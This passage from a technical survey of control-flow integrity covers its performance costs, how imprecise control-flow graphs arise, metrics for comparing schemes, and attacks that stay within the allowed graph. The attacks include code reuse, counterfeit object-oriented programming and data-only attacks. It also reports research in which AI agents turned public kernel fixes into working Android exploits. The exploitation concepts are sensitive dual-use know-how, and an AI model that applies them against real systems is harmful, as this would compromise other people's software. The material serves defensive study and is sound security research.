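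These were large improvements, but a 16% slowdown still exceeds the roughly 10% that Szekeres and colleagues regarded as the limit for wide adoption. The benchmarks spend nearly all their time computing, so they may overstate the slowdown for software such as a file server, which mostly waits for disks and networks. The prototype also left out most of the possible optimisations.

To test how much hardware could reduce the slowdown from checking jumps, Budiu and colleagues simulated their label instructions on an Alpha processor. The five SPEC2000 programs they ran slowed by 3.75% on average and 7.12% at most. The slowdown was almost the same when they replaced the new instructions with ones that did nothing. It therefore came from the programs' larger size, which caused more instruction cache misses, and not from the checks themselves. But the simulation used a single label for every destination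 and modeled Alpha rather than x86, so it does not directly show how much hardware would reduce the slowdown on x86.

Later software shadow stacks also slowed programs less. Burow and colleagues measured a 3.65% slowdown on a newer set of SPEC benchmarks. The design they tested kept a pointer to the shadow stack in a dedicated register and used the protected return address without comparing it with the copy on the ordinary stack. About half of the slowdown came from replacing return instructions with ordinary jumps, probably because processors have special circuitry for predicting where returns will go.

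But this design protected the shadow stack only by keeping its location secret. Segments could no longer protect it, because x86 processors do not enforce segment limits in 64-bit mode. When Burow and colleagues added two kinds of hardware memory protection then available from Intel to a version of the design, the slowdown rose to 12% with one and 61% with the other. They call hiding "fundamentally broken" and recommend it only because developers resist anything that slows programs by more than about 5%. Conti and colleagues had already defeated a hidden shadow stack after finding the address of the ordinary stack. Processors with built-in shadow stacks avoid this choice between speed and protection.

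### What the checks stopped

To test the protection, Abadi and colleagues ported 18 of the 20 attacks that Wilander and Kamkar had written to compare defences against buffer overflows. The source code for the other two was not available. The researchers extended the 18 to cover attacks that reuse library code or corrupt pointers less directly. None of them succeeded against the protected programs, while other defences had failed some of the original tests.

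This result is less surprising than it may sound, because all 18 attacks tried to leave the program's control-flow graph, which is what the checks prevent. The attacks were written before the defence existed, so they are also weak evidence of what an attacker would do after studying it.

The researchers also examined real attacks and recently reported flaws by hand. One flaw was in the Windows library that displays JPEG images. A malicious image could replace a pointer to a C++ object, and when the program later tried to dispose of the object, it would call a function of the attacker's choice. An ID-check at that call could limit it to the library's own functions for disposing of objects. The Blaster and Slammer worms would also have failed, because each needed a jump that the graph did not contain.

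Nimda followed a path that was already in the graph, from misreading a web address to starting the command shell, so the ID check at every indirect transfer along the way would have passed.

Abadi and colleagues say results like these are hard to turn into an overall measure of security. Real attacks often depend on small details of a system, so a trivial change can stop a particular exploit without making the system safer. Their evidence is stronger on the type of attack the checks prevent than on how often attackers would find another way in.

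### Keeping other checks in place

Developers also add checks for purposes other than control flow. A program might check a file's name before opening it, but this check is useless if an attacker can jump straight to the instruction that opens the file. On x86, the attacker could also jump to a system call hidden inside a harmless arithmetic instruction.

Control-flow integrity blocks both routes. If the only path in the graph to a sensitive instruction passes through a check, the program has to run the check first. Tools can also rely on this guarantee when they optimise the checks.

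Control-flow integrity can reduce the number of checks needed for *software fault isolation*, which confines a piece of code to its own region of memory by adding a check before each memory access. For example, a program might use a loop to add up the numbers in an array. Without control-flow integrity, an attacker could jump into the middle of the loop with a false address already in a register, so the program has to check the address on every pass. If execution can enter the loop only from the top, the program can check the array's address once, before the loop begins.

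Abadi and colleagues tried this on two small programs, one that searches a linked list and one that computes MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint for data. They compared the slowdown with published figures for three earlier systems, MiSFIT, SASI and PittSFIeld:

| Program | Earlier systems | With control-flow integrity |
|---|---|---|
| List search | 140% (MiSFIT), 260% (SASI) | 22% |
| MD5 | 23% to 50% (PittSFIeld and MiSFIT) | 4.7% |

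The comparison was preliminary because the researchers rewrote some of the code by hand and made simplifying assumptions about how the programs used memory, some of which many real systems do not meet. *XFI*, by Erlingsson, Abadi and colleagues, describes their next system, which automated the rewriting and again relied on a separate verifier. They applied it to software such as device drivers and media decoders. It could give a component access to many separate regions of memory, down to individual bytes, but its memory checks added more overhead. Budiu and colleagues put that overhead at 50% to 90% for programs that access memory heavily.

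The same approach can restrict different parts of a program in different ways. Abadi and colleagues describe a program that copies a file's name into memory that only the file-opening function can access, and checks the name there. An attacker who controls the rest of data memory cannot change the name between when the program checks it and when it opens the file.

LLVM, a mainstream compiler, now includes a version of software fault isolation. It reserves several registers, one of which always holds the starting address of the isolated region. It also has a "jumps-only" setting, which lets the isolated code read and write memory elsewhere but prevents it from transferring control outside its region. This setting is mainly for programs that protect their memory in some other way, such as with Intel's hardware.

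## How exactly can the set of allowed jumps be worked out?

A reader can draw the control-flow graph of the sorting example from a dozen lines of code. For a real program, a tool has to work out which functions each pointer could hold, which researchers call *points-to analysis*. No tool can do this exactly for every program, so the graphs of real programs contain edges that the programs never use.

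### Where surplus edges come from

Suppose a program stores the address of `system` in a function pointer only if a long calculation produces a certain result. To decide whether the pointer can ever hold that address, a tool has to know whether the calculation can produce that result, and a tool that could always work this out would solve the halting problem. Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024) note in *SoK: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* that no analysis can in general be both precise and *sound* (certain never to miss a real target).

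Tools therefore include extra edges rather than risk leaving out a real one, because a missing edge would halt a program that nobody has attacked. A graph with extra edges is called an *over-approximation* of the real one.

Some of the surplus comes from shortcuts in the analysis. Burow, Carr and colleagues, in *Control-Flow Integrity: Precision, Security, and Performance* (2016), give an example much like this one:

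```c
if (a) { fptr = foo; fptr(a); }
else   { fptr = bar; fptr(a); }
```

The upper call can reach only `foo`, and the lower one only `bar`. But a *flow-insensitive* analysis ignores the order of statements, so it treats `fptr` as a variable that may hold either function and allows both at both calls. A *context-insensitive* analysis does not distinguish between the places that call a function. If a function returns whatever pointer it receives, and the program passes it `foo` in one place and `bar` in another, the analysis includes both pointers in the possible results of each call.

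These shortcuts can make the analysis much less precise. Burow, Carr and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Mock and colleagues, who compared the results of three analyses that take such shortcuts with what pointers held while programs ran. The analyses narrowed 14% of the pointers' target sets to a single target, but during the runs 97% of the sets had only one. Part of that gap may come from targets that pointers would hold with other inputs, since each run covers only one input. More careful analyses were too slow for practical programs at the time, though later researchers got them to work on large programs.

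The 2005 prototype by Abadi and colleagues let every indirect call reach any *address-taken* function, meaning one whose address the program uses as a value, for instance by storing it in a pointer or a vtable.

### How merging adds permissions

Even a perfect analysis loses precision if each destination can have only one ID. In the earlier example, the `Shape` and `Circle` versions of the text-description method, `toString`, had to share an ID, so the call on a `Circle` had one extra allowed target.

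The surplus grows quickly with more subtypes. Suppose `Shape` has ten subtypes with their own `toString` methods, and the program calls the method once on each of the eleven types. The exact graph has 21 edges, eleven from the call on a `Shape` and one from each of the other calls. If all the methods share an ID, each of the eleven calls can reach all eleven methods, for a total of 121 edges. A call on a `Circle` can then run the method for a `Square`, which the program itself would never make it do. The single call on a `Shape` is enough to cause this, because it can run any of the methods and so links them all together.

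Newer compilers avoid the problem by checking whether a destination belongs to a set instead of comparing IDs. For example, a compiler can give each type a row of bits that marks the vtables its calls may use. Two types can then share some allowed vtables without having to share all of them.

### Four policies for one small program

A tool that cannot compute the exact targets needs a rule for choosing approximate ones. To compare the main rules, consider a C++ program with twelve functions:

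- `lt`, `gt` and `same_day` each take two integers and return true or false. The program passes `lt` and `gt` to `sort`, and `same_day` to `group`.
- `log_error` takes a piece of text and returns nothing. The program calls it through a pointer.
- The program calls `sort`, `group`, `read_file` and `run_command` only directly and never uses their addresses as values.
- `Shape`, its subtypes `Circle` and `Square`, and an unrelated class called `Invoice` each have a `toString` method. Their vtables contain the addresses of these four methods.

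The number of permitted targets for two of the program's indirect calls depends on the policy:

| Policy | Comparison call in `sort` | `toString` call on a `Circle` |
|---|---|---|
| Any function start | 12 | 12 |
| Any address-taken function | 8 | 8 |
| Matching type signature | 3 | 4 |
| Matching class hierarchy, one ID per family | does not apply | 3 |
| Matching class hierarchy, one set per type | does not apply | 1 |
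| Targets the program really uses | 2 | 1 |

A function's *type signature* consists of the types of its arguments and result. The count of four applies to a policy that ignores which class a method belongs to, so the `Circle` call can also reach the method for an `Invoice`. A compiler can use the class hierarchy to rule that out, but the hierarchy doesn't cover plain function pointers such as the one in `sort`, so the compiler needs another rule for those.

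The address-taken policy removes `run_command`, which is probably the function an attacker would most like to reach. But this protection is fragile, because if a programmer added one line storing the address of `run_command` in a pointer, every indirect call in the program could reach it. Under the signature policy, only calls that expect a function of the same type could reach it.

Other policies fall between these. The forward-edge checks that Tice and colleagues built for LLVM could put all functions in one class, or group them by number of arguments, rough kinds of argument, or full signature. Burow, Carr and colleagues found that these settings produced 1, 6, 12 and 40 classes for a benchmark based on the Perl interpreter. For a chess program, all four settings produced a single class, so the extra precision made no difference.

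Researchers call policies *coarse-grained* or *fine-grained* but disagree about the boundary between them. Becker and colleagues call a scheme coarse-grained if it has the same number of classes, usually a small one, for every program, and fine-grained if the number depends on the program. By this definition, the function-start and address-taken policies are coarse-grained, and those based on signatures or class hierarchies are fine-grained. Burow, Carr and colleagues would prefer to drop both terms because authors use them inconsistently. The 2005 system is hard to classify because its forward edges were coarse, but its shadow stack restricted returns more tightly than many later schemes did.

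### Protecting programs without their source code

A compiler has access to the signature of every function, but finished machine code usually doesn't contain this information. Around 2013, several groups tried to protect commercial software without its source code and settled for coarse-grained policies.

Abadi and colleagues had also worked on finished programs, but they used relocation information, which identifies the places in a program that hold addresses. Linux programs rarely include it, so Zhang and Sekar built bin-CFI, a tool that guesses the targets, which they described in *Control Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries* (2013; COTS means "commercial off-the-shelf"). The tool looks at every sequence of four bytes in the program's code and data, and accepts the value as a possible target if it could be the address of an instruction in the program.

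Real programs also break the simple model in which calls go to functions and returns go back to callers. Code that switches between threads may use a return instruction to jump to a function, and a C++ error may send execution back to a caller at a point that doesn't follow a call. To avoid halting such programs, bin-CFI allows these destinations for every return. Zhang and Sekar tested it on more than 300 MB of software, including Firefox and the standard C library, and measured a slowdown of about 8.5% on the SPEC benchmarks.

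*Practical Control Flow Integrity & Randomization for Binary Executables* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2013) presents CCFIR, which collects all legal targets in a special section of the program, in random order, and lets indirect transfers go only there. According to *Out Of Control* (Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014), bin-CFI has two classes of destination and CCFIR has three. CCFIR's extra class separates return addresses inside security-sensitive functions from all the others.

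Other defences saved time by not checking every jump. kBouncer, for instance, reads the processor's record of its last 16 branches only when the program calls an important Windows function. It raises an alarm if a return went to a place that does not follow a call, or if the record contains a suspiciously long chain of short code fragments.

In 2014, three papers showed that an attacker could still find enough usable fragments for return-oriented programming, contrary to what the designers of these systems had argued.

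Göktaş and colleagues modelled the rules of CCFIR, the strictest of the three binary schemes they examined. Under these rules, an attacker can still use code that follows a call or begins a function. Such fragments tend to be longer than those in ordinary return-oriented programming and have more side effects, which makes them harder to combine. But the researchers found plenty of them in common Windows software, and adapted a real exploit for Internet Explorer 8 to work under CCFIR's rules.

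In *Stitching the Gadgets*, Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014) combined the strictest version of each rule from five systems, including bin-CFI and kBouncer, into a single policy stricter than any of the five. They also limited the attacker to code from one 848 kB Windows library, which nearly every major Windows program loads. The permitted fragments in that library were still enough for arbitrary computation. Stricter limits on chains of short fragments would not have been an easy fix, because normal programs also produce such chains and would set off false alarms.

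The third paper, Carlini and Wagner's *ROP is Still Dangerous*, also showed ways around kBouncer and a similar defence called ROPecker.

These results count against the view of Abadi and colleagues that even one or two IDs would give significant protection. Such a policy blocks jumps into the middle of functions, but an attack can succeed without them. The most damaging thing the policy allowed was a return to the instruction after any call in the program. If a coarse forward-edge policy is combined with a shadow stack, such returns are no longer allowed, so the attacks do not directly apply.

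Conti and colleagues credit this work with turning researchers towards fine-grained schemes. Programs without source code remain hard to protect well. *Efficient Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries via Arm BTI* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes many schemes for such programs as weak on forward edges because the analysis of machine code is imprecise.

### Attacks built from whole methods

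A shadow stack does not stop an attack that never corrupts a return address. In 2015 Schuster and colleagues described *counterfeit object-oriented programming*, which uses whole C++ methods as its building blocks. The attacker places fake objects in data memory, each pointing to one of the program's real vtables. When the program calls methods on these objects as usual, it runs existing methods in a combination the attacker chose. With enough suitable methods, this also allows arbitrary computation.

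Every call in such an attack reaches the start of an address-taken function, and every method returns to its caller, so coarse-grained checks accept the whole sequence. In the twelve-function program, an address-taken policy would let a call on a `Circle` run the method for an `Invoice`, or even `log_error`.

The attack depends on calls that violate C++ type rules. Becker and colleagues conclude that it works against schemes that treat all marked functions alike, such as the first version of Microsoft's Control Flow Guard, but not against type-based ones such as LLVM's. A policy that checks signatures but not classes would still allow some of these calls, since the `Circle` call could reach the `Invoice` method.

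Fine-grained policies that rely on points-to analysis have a different weakness, which Evans and colleagues demonstrated the same year in *Control Jujutsu*. Programmers often design software so that others can add modules to it. A web server, for instance, may call many kinds of plug-in through the same few pointers. Burow, Carr and colleagues explain that this design forces even a detailed points-to analysis to merge classes, which can then be large enough to allow arbitrary computation.

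### Why a 99% reduction can mean little

The designers of coarse-grained schemes had numbers that made their protection look strong. Zhang and Sekar proposed the most common one, *average indirect target reduction*, or AIR. For a program with *n* indirect transfers,

AIR = (1/*n*) × Σ (1 − |*Tⱼ*| / *S*)

where |*Tⱼ*| is the number of targets that the policy allows for transfer *j*, and *S* is the number of possible targets without protection. An x86 processor can jump to any byte of code, so *S* is the size of the code in bytes.

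By this measure, bin-CFI scored 98.86% on the SPEC benchmarks, and a policy like the 2005 prototype's scored 99.13%. But a rule that only stops jumps into the middle of an instruction scored 79.27%, because most bytes of x86 code are not the start of an instruction.

Carlini and colleagues show that a program with a high AIR can still be vulnerable. In a program with 10 MB of executable code, an AIR of 99% leaves about 100,000 possible targets. A code-reuse attack needs only a handful of useful fragments, which an attacker can usually find among far fewer targets.

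AIR scores also barely differ between good and bad policies. If the twelve functions above take up 10,000 bytes, the function-start policy scores 99.88% for the two calls in the table, and a policy with no surplus targets scores 99.985%.

AIR is also an average, so a policy can score well and still leave a large gap. Suppose a policy restricts 99 of a program's 100 indirect transfers to one target each and leaves the last one unchecked. The AIR is about 99%, but an attacker who can reach the unchecked transfer can jump anywhere.

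Carlini and colleagues propose a *basic exploitation test* to expose weak schemes. The tester writes a very small program that uses common libraries and contains a realistic memory error, then protects it with the scheme. The tester picks a goal for the attacker: running any code with all the program's permissions, running code with limited access to the operating system, or only reading secrets from memory. If an attacker can reach the goal, the scheme fails, because a larger program would offer more code to reuse. Passing proves very little, since a larger program might still be vulnerable.

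They applied the test to a coarse-grained policy that was stricter than several published ones. The program was a short piece of C with a stack overflow and a memory leak, linked to the standard C library. The policy reduced the possible targets from 1,850,580 to 19,611 and had an AIR of 99.06%, but it failed for all three goals. Five permitted fragments in the C library were enough to defeat it.

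### Comparing schemes for precision and speed

To distinguish schemes with nearly identical AIR scores, Burow, Carr and colleagues divide the number of equivalence classes by the size of the largest class. A policy scores well if it has many classes and none is very large. In the twelve-function program, the address-taken policy has one class of eight functions and scores 0.125. The signature policy has three classes, the largest with four functions, and scores 0.75. Also splitting the `toString` methods by class hierarchy gives four classes, the largest with three functions, and a score of 1.33.

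The researchers then counted the classes that several real schemes produced for the SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks. Lockdown works on compiled programs and creates one class per library. LLVM's scheme and MCFI, a research system, both use types. πCFI uses the same analysis as MCFI but activates edges only as the program runs. For comparison, the researchers recorded which indirect calls each benchmark made during a run and counted each calling location as its own class.

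| Forward-edge classes | Perl interpreter | gcc compiler | XML processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| LLVM 3.9 | 36 | 94 | 260 |
| MCFI | 38 | 98 | 1,534 |
| πCFI | 30 | 90 | 1,200 |
| Observed during a run | 83 | 197 | 1,402 |

The type-based schemes are clearly more precise than Lockdown but harder to rank against each other. MCFI's typical class was smaller than those of the earlier LLVM checks by Tice and colleagues, but its largest classes were at least as big. LLVM 3.9 had fewer very large classes but a bigger typical one. Which scheme is safer depends on whether an attacker can use the few large classes, a question Burow, Carr and colleagues leave open. Counting classes is also a flawed way to compare schemes, because a higher count is treated as better. πCFI has fewer classes than MCFI because it keeps some of them out of an attacker's reach, so it scores worse.

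The schemes they timed were all fairly fast. LLVM 3.7, which checked only calls involving C++ objects, slowed the benchmarks by 1.1% on average, and LLVM 3.9, which checked all indirect calls, slowed them by 4.4%. The average slowdown was 2.3% for Control Flow Guard, which has a single class, and 4.0% for πCFI, or 5.8% with a compiler setting that makes πCFI's checks on returns more precise. These averages cover different sets of benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little. They also can't be compared directly with the 16% slowdown that Abadi and colleagues measured on older hardware, partly because most of these schemes leave returns unchecked.

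A stricter policy is also more likely to treat a legitimate call as an attack, because programmers sometimes convert a pointer to a type that doesn't match the function it points to. The researchers had to patch three benchmarks before LLVM 3.9 would run them without reporting a violation, and seven before they could test πCFI.

Burow, Carr and colleagues recommend that future systems use an analysis that accounts for both order and context for forward edges, and a shadow stack for returns. They do not claim that their measure settles how secure a scheme is. They would prefer to have skilled people attack each protected program, but that would require deciding how many attackers to use, which programs to give them and how to combine the results.

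Becker and colleagues list five measures that researchers had proposed by 2024, including AIR and the one by Burow, Carr and colleagues, and point out that all five count targets but ignore what an attacker could do with them. If the comparison call in `sort` can reach one surplus function, all five give the same result whether that function is `same_day` or `run_command`. A newer measure uses the number and length of the paths from an indirect call to the operating system, but Becker and colleagues object that a short path is not necessarily easy to exploit. Other researchers have developed ways to rate how useful a code fragment is to an attacker, but Becker and colleagues knew of no evaluation of control-flow integrity that had used them.

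## What can an attacker do without leaving the allowed graph?

Many attacks on control-flow integrity use surplus edges, which a perfect graph would not contain. In 2015, Carlini and colleagues assumed that the defender had a perfect graph and found that attackers could still do serious damage in most of the programs they studied, because a program's normal paths often lead to powerful operations.

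### The strictest graph that still lets a program work

Carlini and colleagues define *fully-precise static CFI* as a policy that allows an indirect transfer along an edge if and only if some benign run of the program uses that edge. One could imagine deriving this policy by deleting edges from an over-approximate graph until any further deletion would break the program. In the sorting example, the comparison call could reach only `lt` and `gt`.

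The policy is static because the permitted targets never change during a run. A program can also use a shadow stack, which does change during a run, and the researchers studied the policy with and without one.

Nobody knows how to build fully-precise static CFI, but it is a useful test because it separates the weaknesses of CFI itself from those of particular tools. When researchers defeated bin-CFI, its designers could argue that a better graph would have stopped the attack. A better graph can't stop an attack that works against the fully-precise one, because every sound static policy allows at least the same edges.

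### Three ways to stay inside the graph

Suppose a server handles each request with the function below, and an error in `parse` lets an attacker change any data in memory:

```c
void handle(request *req, user *u) {
    if (!u->is_admin) count_guest();
    parse(req);                           // contains a memory error
    if (u->is_admin) delete_record(req);
    req->print(req);                      // print_summary or print_full
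    run_program(backup_tool);             // backup_tool holds a file name
}
```

The attacker could change the file name in `backup_tool` so that the last line starts a different program. The server itself would execute the same instructions as for an ordinary request. Carlini and colleagues reserve the term *data-only attack* for cases like this, in which the whole sequence of instructions could also occur in a benign run.

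If the attacker sets `is_admin` to true after the server has counted the visitor as a guest, the server deletes a record as if for an administrator. No benign run does both. But an `if` statement compiles to a direct branch, so control-flow integrity adds no check there. Both outcomes of the `if` are in the graph, and a static policy doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

Later authors often call this a data-only attack too, because it corrupts no code address. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), which tests a processor design against induced hardware errors, gives an overwritten `UserAuthenticated` flag as an example.

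The attacker could also change the pointer `print` from `print_summary` to `print_full` to get details that guests should not see. This does corrupt a code address, but the server legitimately calls `print_full` for administrators, so the edge is in the graph and the check passes. Carlini and colleagues call this *control-flow bending*, as opposed to hijacking. Their term covers any attack in which every transfer follows the graph, including the changes to `backup_tool` and `is_admin`.

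### Six real programs

Carlini and colleagues chose six programs with known memory errors: the web servers nginx and Apache, the file-sharing client smbclient, the network analyser Wireshark, the PDF viewer Xpdf, and the MySQL database client. Because nobody can build the policy they were testing, they checked by hand that every indirect transfer in their attacks also occurred in normal use.

Their attacker can write anything to data memory, but only at one point during the run, and so is weaker than the attacker in the 2005 theorem.

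The study asked whether each program's bug would give an attacker this control of memory, and what the attacker could then achieve. The last two columns of this table assume that the attacker has control of memory, even where the bug did not provide it:

| Program | Did the bug give control of memory? | Worst outcome without a shadow stack | Worst outcome with a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | Yes | Arbitrary code | Leaked data |
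| Apache | No | Arbitrary code | Arbitrary code |
| smbclient | Yes | Arbitrary code | Arbitrary code |
| Wireshark | Yes | Arbitrary code | Arbitrary code |
| Xpdf | Not tested | Arbitrary code | Confined code |
| MySQL client | Not tested | Arbitrary code | Confined code |

"Arbitrary code" here means the attacker can use all the program's permissions or has equivalent power. "Confined code" means the attacker can compute anything within the program's memory but has only limited access to the operating system.

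The researchers conclude that powerful attacks remain possible in five of the six programs. The exception is Apache, where the bug was useful only if it led to a corrupted function pointer, and control-flow integrity blocked that step. They showed that the bug itself still gave an attacker control of memory in only three of the five. For the other two, Xpdf and the MySQL client, they could not reproduce the public exploits and so assumed this control.

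Without a shadow stack, even a perfect static policy must let a function return to every place that calls it. Common library functions have many callers, and some can overwrite their own return addresses if an attacker controls their arguments. This lets the attacker move between distant parts of the program along permitted edges. A shadow stack prevented arbitrary code execution in nginx, Xpdf and the MySQL client.

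In nginx, only a separate master process runs the code that starts other programs, and the processes that handle requests have no path to it. With control-flow integrity and a shadow stack, an attacker in a request-handling process could still read any file that nginx could access, but Carlini and colleagues believe that the attacker could not start a new program. This separated the server's privileges without extra effort.

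smbclient gained almost nothing. Its purpose is to carry out a user's commands on a file server, so an attacker with control of memory can make it perform any action that the user could. Wireshark can save files wherever its user can, and overwriting the right file is as useful to an attacker as running code. The study covered only a few programs, but it suggests that the value of control-flow integrity depends heavily on what a program's normal paths can do.

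The researchers also showed that a single call to `printf`, C's routine for formatted output, could perform arbitrary computation if an attacker controlled its arguments, even with a shadow stack in place. This worked in every program they tested except nginx, whose own version of `printf` lacked the feature that writes to memory. Linux and Windows compilers offer ways to restrict that feature, so the result applies less to software built with those protections.

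### From one changed value to arbitrary computation

Attacks on data are older than control-flow integrity, as the early Unix login flag shows. But in 2005 researchers generally thought they were rare against real software. *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues, challenged that view the same year Abadi and colleagues published their defence.

They took known memory errors in five servers and tried to gain the same privileges as the usual attacks without changing the control flow. The data they targeted fell into four groups:

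- **User identity:** an FTP server stored the user's ID in memory and later used it to set its own privileges.
- **Configuration:** a web server and a Telnet server stored the locations of programs they would run.
- **User input:** another web server checked a requested address and then used it again later, by which time an attacker could have substituted a different one.
- **Decisions:** an SSH server recorded in a single variable whether a user had logged in.

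All five attacks gained the privileges of the server. The SSH demonstration was incomplete because the researchers switched off a checksum test instead of computing a valid checksum.

Chen and colleagues found these attacks harder to build than ordinary ones. They had to study how each program worked, and they failed to attack the mail server Sendmail, which they knew less well. They also could not exploit many promising values because the program set them after the memory error or had finished using them before it.

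This suggests the simple defence of keeping important values in memory for as short a time as possible. The SSH server could have stopped the attack with one line of code that reset its login variable after reading each packet and before checking the password.

It was unclear whether an attacker could do more than change or leak a few important values until *Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single memory error can be enough for arbitrary computation without changing any code address. The attacker uses operations the program already performs, such as adding two numbers or copying a value, and corrupts the variables involved to choose what the program adds or copies. The attacker also controls the condition of a loop, so that the program repeats these operations in a useful order.

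This resembles return-oriented programming, but the attacker has fewer fragments to choose from. Each one must lie on a legitimate path, and it must leave its result in memory because the program may overwrite the registers before the next fragment runs.

Hu and colleagues searched nine programs and found 7,518 usable operations, of which known bugs could reach 1,273. Eight of the programs had enough kinds of operation for arbitrary computation in principle. The researchers confirmed that an attacker could combine the operations in two of the programs, though much of the work was done by hand. They also built three complete attacks. One defeated a particular implementation of control-flow integrity by changing the permissions of read-only memory, which shows that an attack can follow the graph and still undermine the assumptions behind the defence.

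### Automating the attacks

Most attackers do not need arbitrary computation. Johannesmeyer, Slowinska and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Data-Only Attack Generation*, point out that attackers can often achieve their goals by controlling what a program passes to the operating system when it opens a file, sends data or starts another program. Programs make these requests during normal work, so the attacker does not need to change the program's control flow to trigger them.

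Their tool, Einstein, runs a server's test suite and tracks which values in memory reach such requests unchanged. It then replaces those values and checks whether the result is a working exploit. The researchers assume that the attacker can already write to memory and knows its layout, and that the server has control-flow integrity and a shadow stack.

The tool Einstein found thousands of vulnerable requests in five widely used servers, although the tests exercised only 27% to 49% of each server's code. For nginx, it produced 944 working exploits, compared with two from an earlier tool. Most offered limited control, but 17 let an attacker choose a file and what to write to it, and 41 let an attacker choose what data to send and where to send it.

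One of the 944 exploits made nginx start a program of the attacker's choice, which Carlini and colleagues had thought impossible with a shadow stack. Both results may hold, because Carlini's 2015 argument was about the processes that handle requests, while the exploit depends on changing data in the master process. Johannesmeyer and colleagues assume that a bug allows this change, but do not show that a bug in a request-handling process would.

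Research on automating data-oriented programming also continues. Earlier tools took an attack written as a program and searched at length for memory contents that would carry it out. *Sound and Efficient Generation of Data-Oriented Exploits via Programming Language Synthesis* (2025) proposes using programming language synthesis instead. In their survey *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (2019), Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues wrote that nobody had adequately addressed the threat. Chong came to the same conclusion in a later survey, *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025).

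Recent evidence comes from Android, whose kernel uses control-flow integrity. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave AI agents public fixes for Linux bugs and asked them to attack Android kernels that still lacked them. The agents used publicly available models and received no advice on how to attack a kernel. They triggered 38 of 152 candidate bugs from an ordinary app and turned 17 into verified exploits that took full control of the system with its usual protections on.

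Most of these exploits worked by corrupting data. Seven edited the record of a process's privileges, and six changed a pointer to that record. Five altered page tables, which determine what memory a process can access, and three changed cached copies of executable files. Some exploits used more than one method.

One exploit, a case of control-flow bending, replaced a permission-checking function with another of the same type, so the call passed the kernel's check. A more precise graph might have prevented this substitution, but it would not have prevented an edit to the privilege record.

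Shehada and Qian did not measure how much control-flow integrity hindered the agents. They did not repeat the task with the protection off, and most of the 21 failed attempts ended because the budget ran out. But their results weaken one reassurance from 2005, when Chen and colleagues needed lengthy manual work to learn how each program behaved. With Shehada and Qian's agents, a successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model fees.

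### Protecting the data as well

Several defences address what control-flow integrity leaves open, either by checking more of the program's data or by preventing the memory error itself.

**Code-pointer integrity** protects the code addresses in memory, along with the pointers that lead to them. In the example server, an attacker could no longer change `print`, even to another permitted function. Protecting so few pointers adds much less overhead than checking every pointer, as SoftBound does. But `is_admin` and `backup_tool` remain exposed, since neither is a code address.

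**Data-flow integrity** applies the idea of a fixed graph to data. *Securing Software by Enforcing Data-Flow Integrity* (Castro, Costa and Harris, 2006) observes that almost all these attacks write data to unintended locations. To detect such writes, an analysis works out, for each instruction that reads a value, which instructions may have written it. As the program runs, it records the last instruction to write to each location and, before using a value, checks that the recorded instruction is one of those allowed. If only the login code may set `is_admin`, the program stops when it reads a value that `parse` wrote there.

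Programs read memory far more often than they make indirect jumps, so checking every read slows them down a lot. Johannesmeyer and colleagues say that comprehensive versions of this defense have not been widely adopted because they are slow or require major changes to software or hardware. Selective versions check only some values, such as those passed to the operating system, but they have the same problem as control-flow graphs. If the analysis cannot tell which instructions may have written a value, it has to allow more instructions than it should.

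One of the nginx exploits takes advantage of this by changing text that passes through up to five function calls before nginx writes it to an error log. Tracing every legitimate source of that text is difficult, and a recent selective system did not try to protect such writes.

**Memory-safe languages** prevent the original error, and so all three attacks on the example server. Rust, for instance, rules out many memory errors at compile time and checks array bounds while the program runs. Becker and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the security problems in large code bases to memory errors. They expect moving existing C and C++ code to Rust to take years, and consider it infeasible for many projects with limited budgets. Rewriting a program also doesn't remove mistakes in its logic, such as the faulty parsing that Nimda exploited.

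Memory tagging can catch many memory errors in existing C and C++ code. On Arm processors that support it, each 16-byte block of memory has a four-bit tag, and each pointer carries the tag of the memory it should access. The processor reports an error if the two differ. There are only 16 possible tags, so an invalid pointer may match by chance, and an attacker who learns the tags may be able to avoid detection. Tagging therefore relies partly on secrecy, which Abadi and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also requires processor support and uses some extra memory and time.

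**Capability hardware**, such as CHERI, gives a firmer guarantee. It replaces each ordinary pointer with a *capability*, which holds an address, the bounds of the memory it may access, and the permitted uses. Software cannot forge a capability, and the processor stops any access outside the bounds. This approach requires new processors, and its pointers take up twice as much space. Programs must also be recompiled, and some need changes to their source code.

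Even so, a capability's bounds usually cover a whole object. If a text buffer and `is_admin` were fields of the same object, the buffer could overflow into `is_admin` undetected unless the compiler set tighter bounds. Detecting the use of freed memory requires an additional mechanism.

Control-flow integrity remains useful alongside software checks on data, because it keeps attackers from jumping past them.

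### Was control-flow integrity meant to stop these attacks?

A defender of control-flow integrity can reply that it was never meant to stop attacks that stay inside the graph. Becker and colleagues say that data-only attacks fall outside its usual attacker model. The guarantee does not cover these attacks, although the attacker in the 2005 model can already change any data. The theorem guarantees only that execution will follow the graph, and it does so in every attack by Carlini and colleagues. Abadi and colleagues also acknowledged this limit when they discussed Nimda.

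But developers want more from control-flow integrity than execution that stays on a graph. Becker and colleagues describe its purpose as preventing even a strong attacker from executing arbitrary code. It can fail to do that even with a perfect graph and a shadow stack, as attacks on smbclient and Wireshark show. Chen and colleagues warned in 2005 that control-flow integrity might not be "a sufficiently accurate approximation of software security."

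Carlini and colleagues still think CFI is worth having if it includes a shadow stack. It makes some bugs useless to attackers, as in Apache, and forces them to design a separate attack for each program. It also limits them to the system calls that the program's own paths can reach.

Tailoring each attack is becoming easier as tools like Einstein and AI agents do more of the work. The limit on what the program can do is a more lasting obstacle because it doesn't depend on how much effort an attacker can put in. This limit helps most in programs like nginx, where the code exposed to attackers has no path to the most dangerous operations.

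## How is control-flow integrity built into today's systems, and how much of it is switched on?

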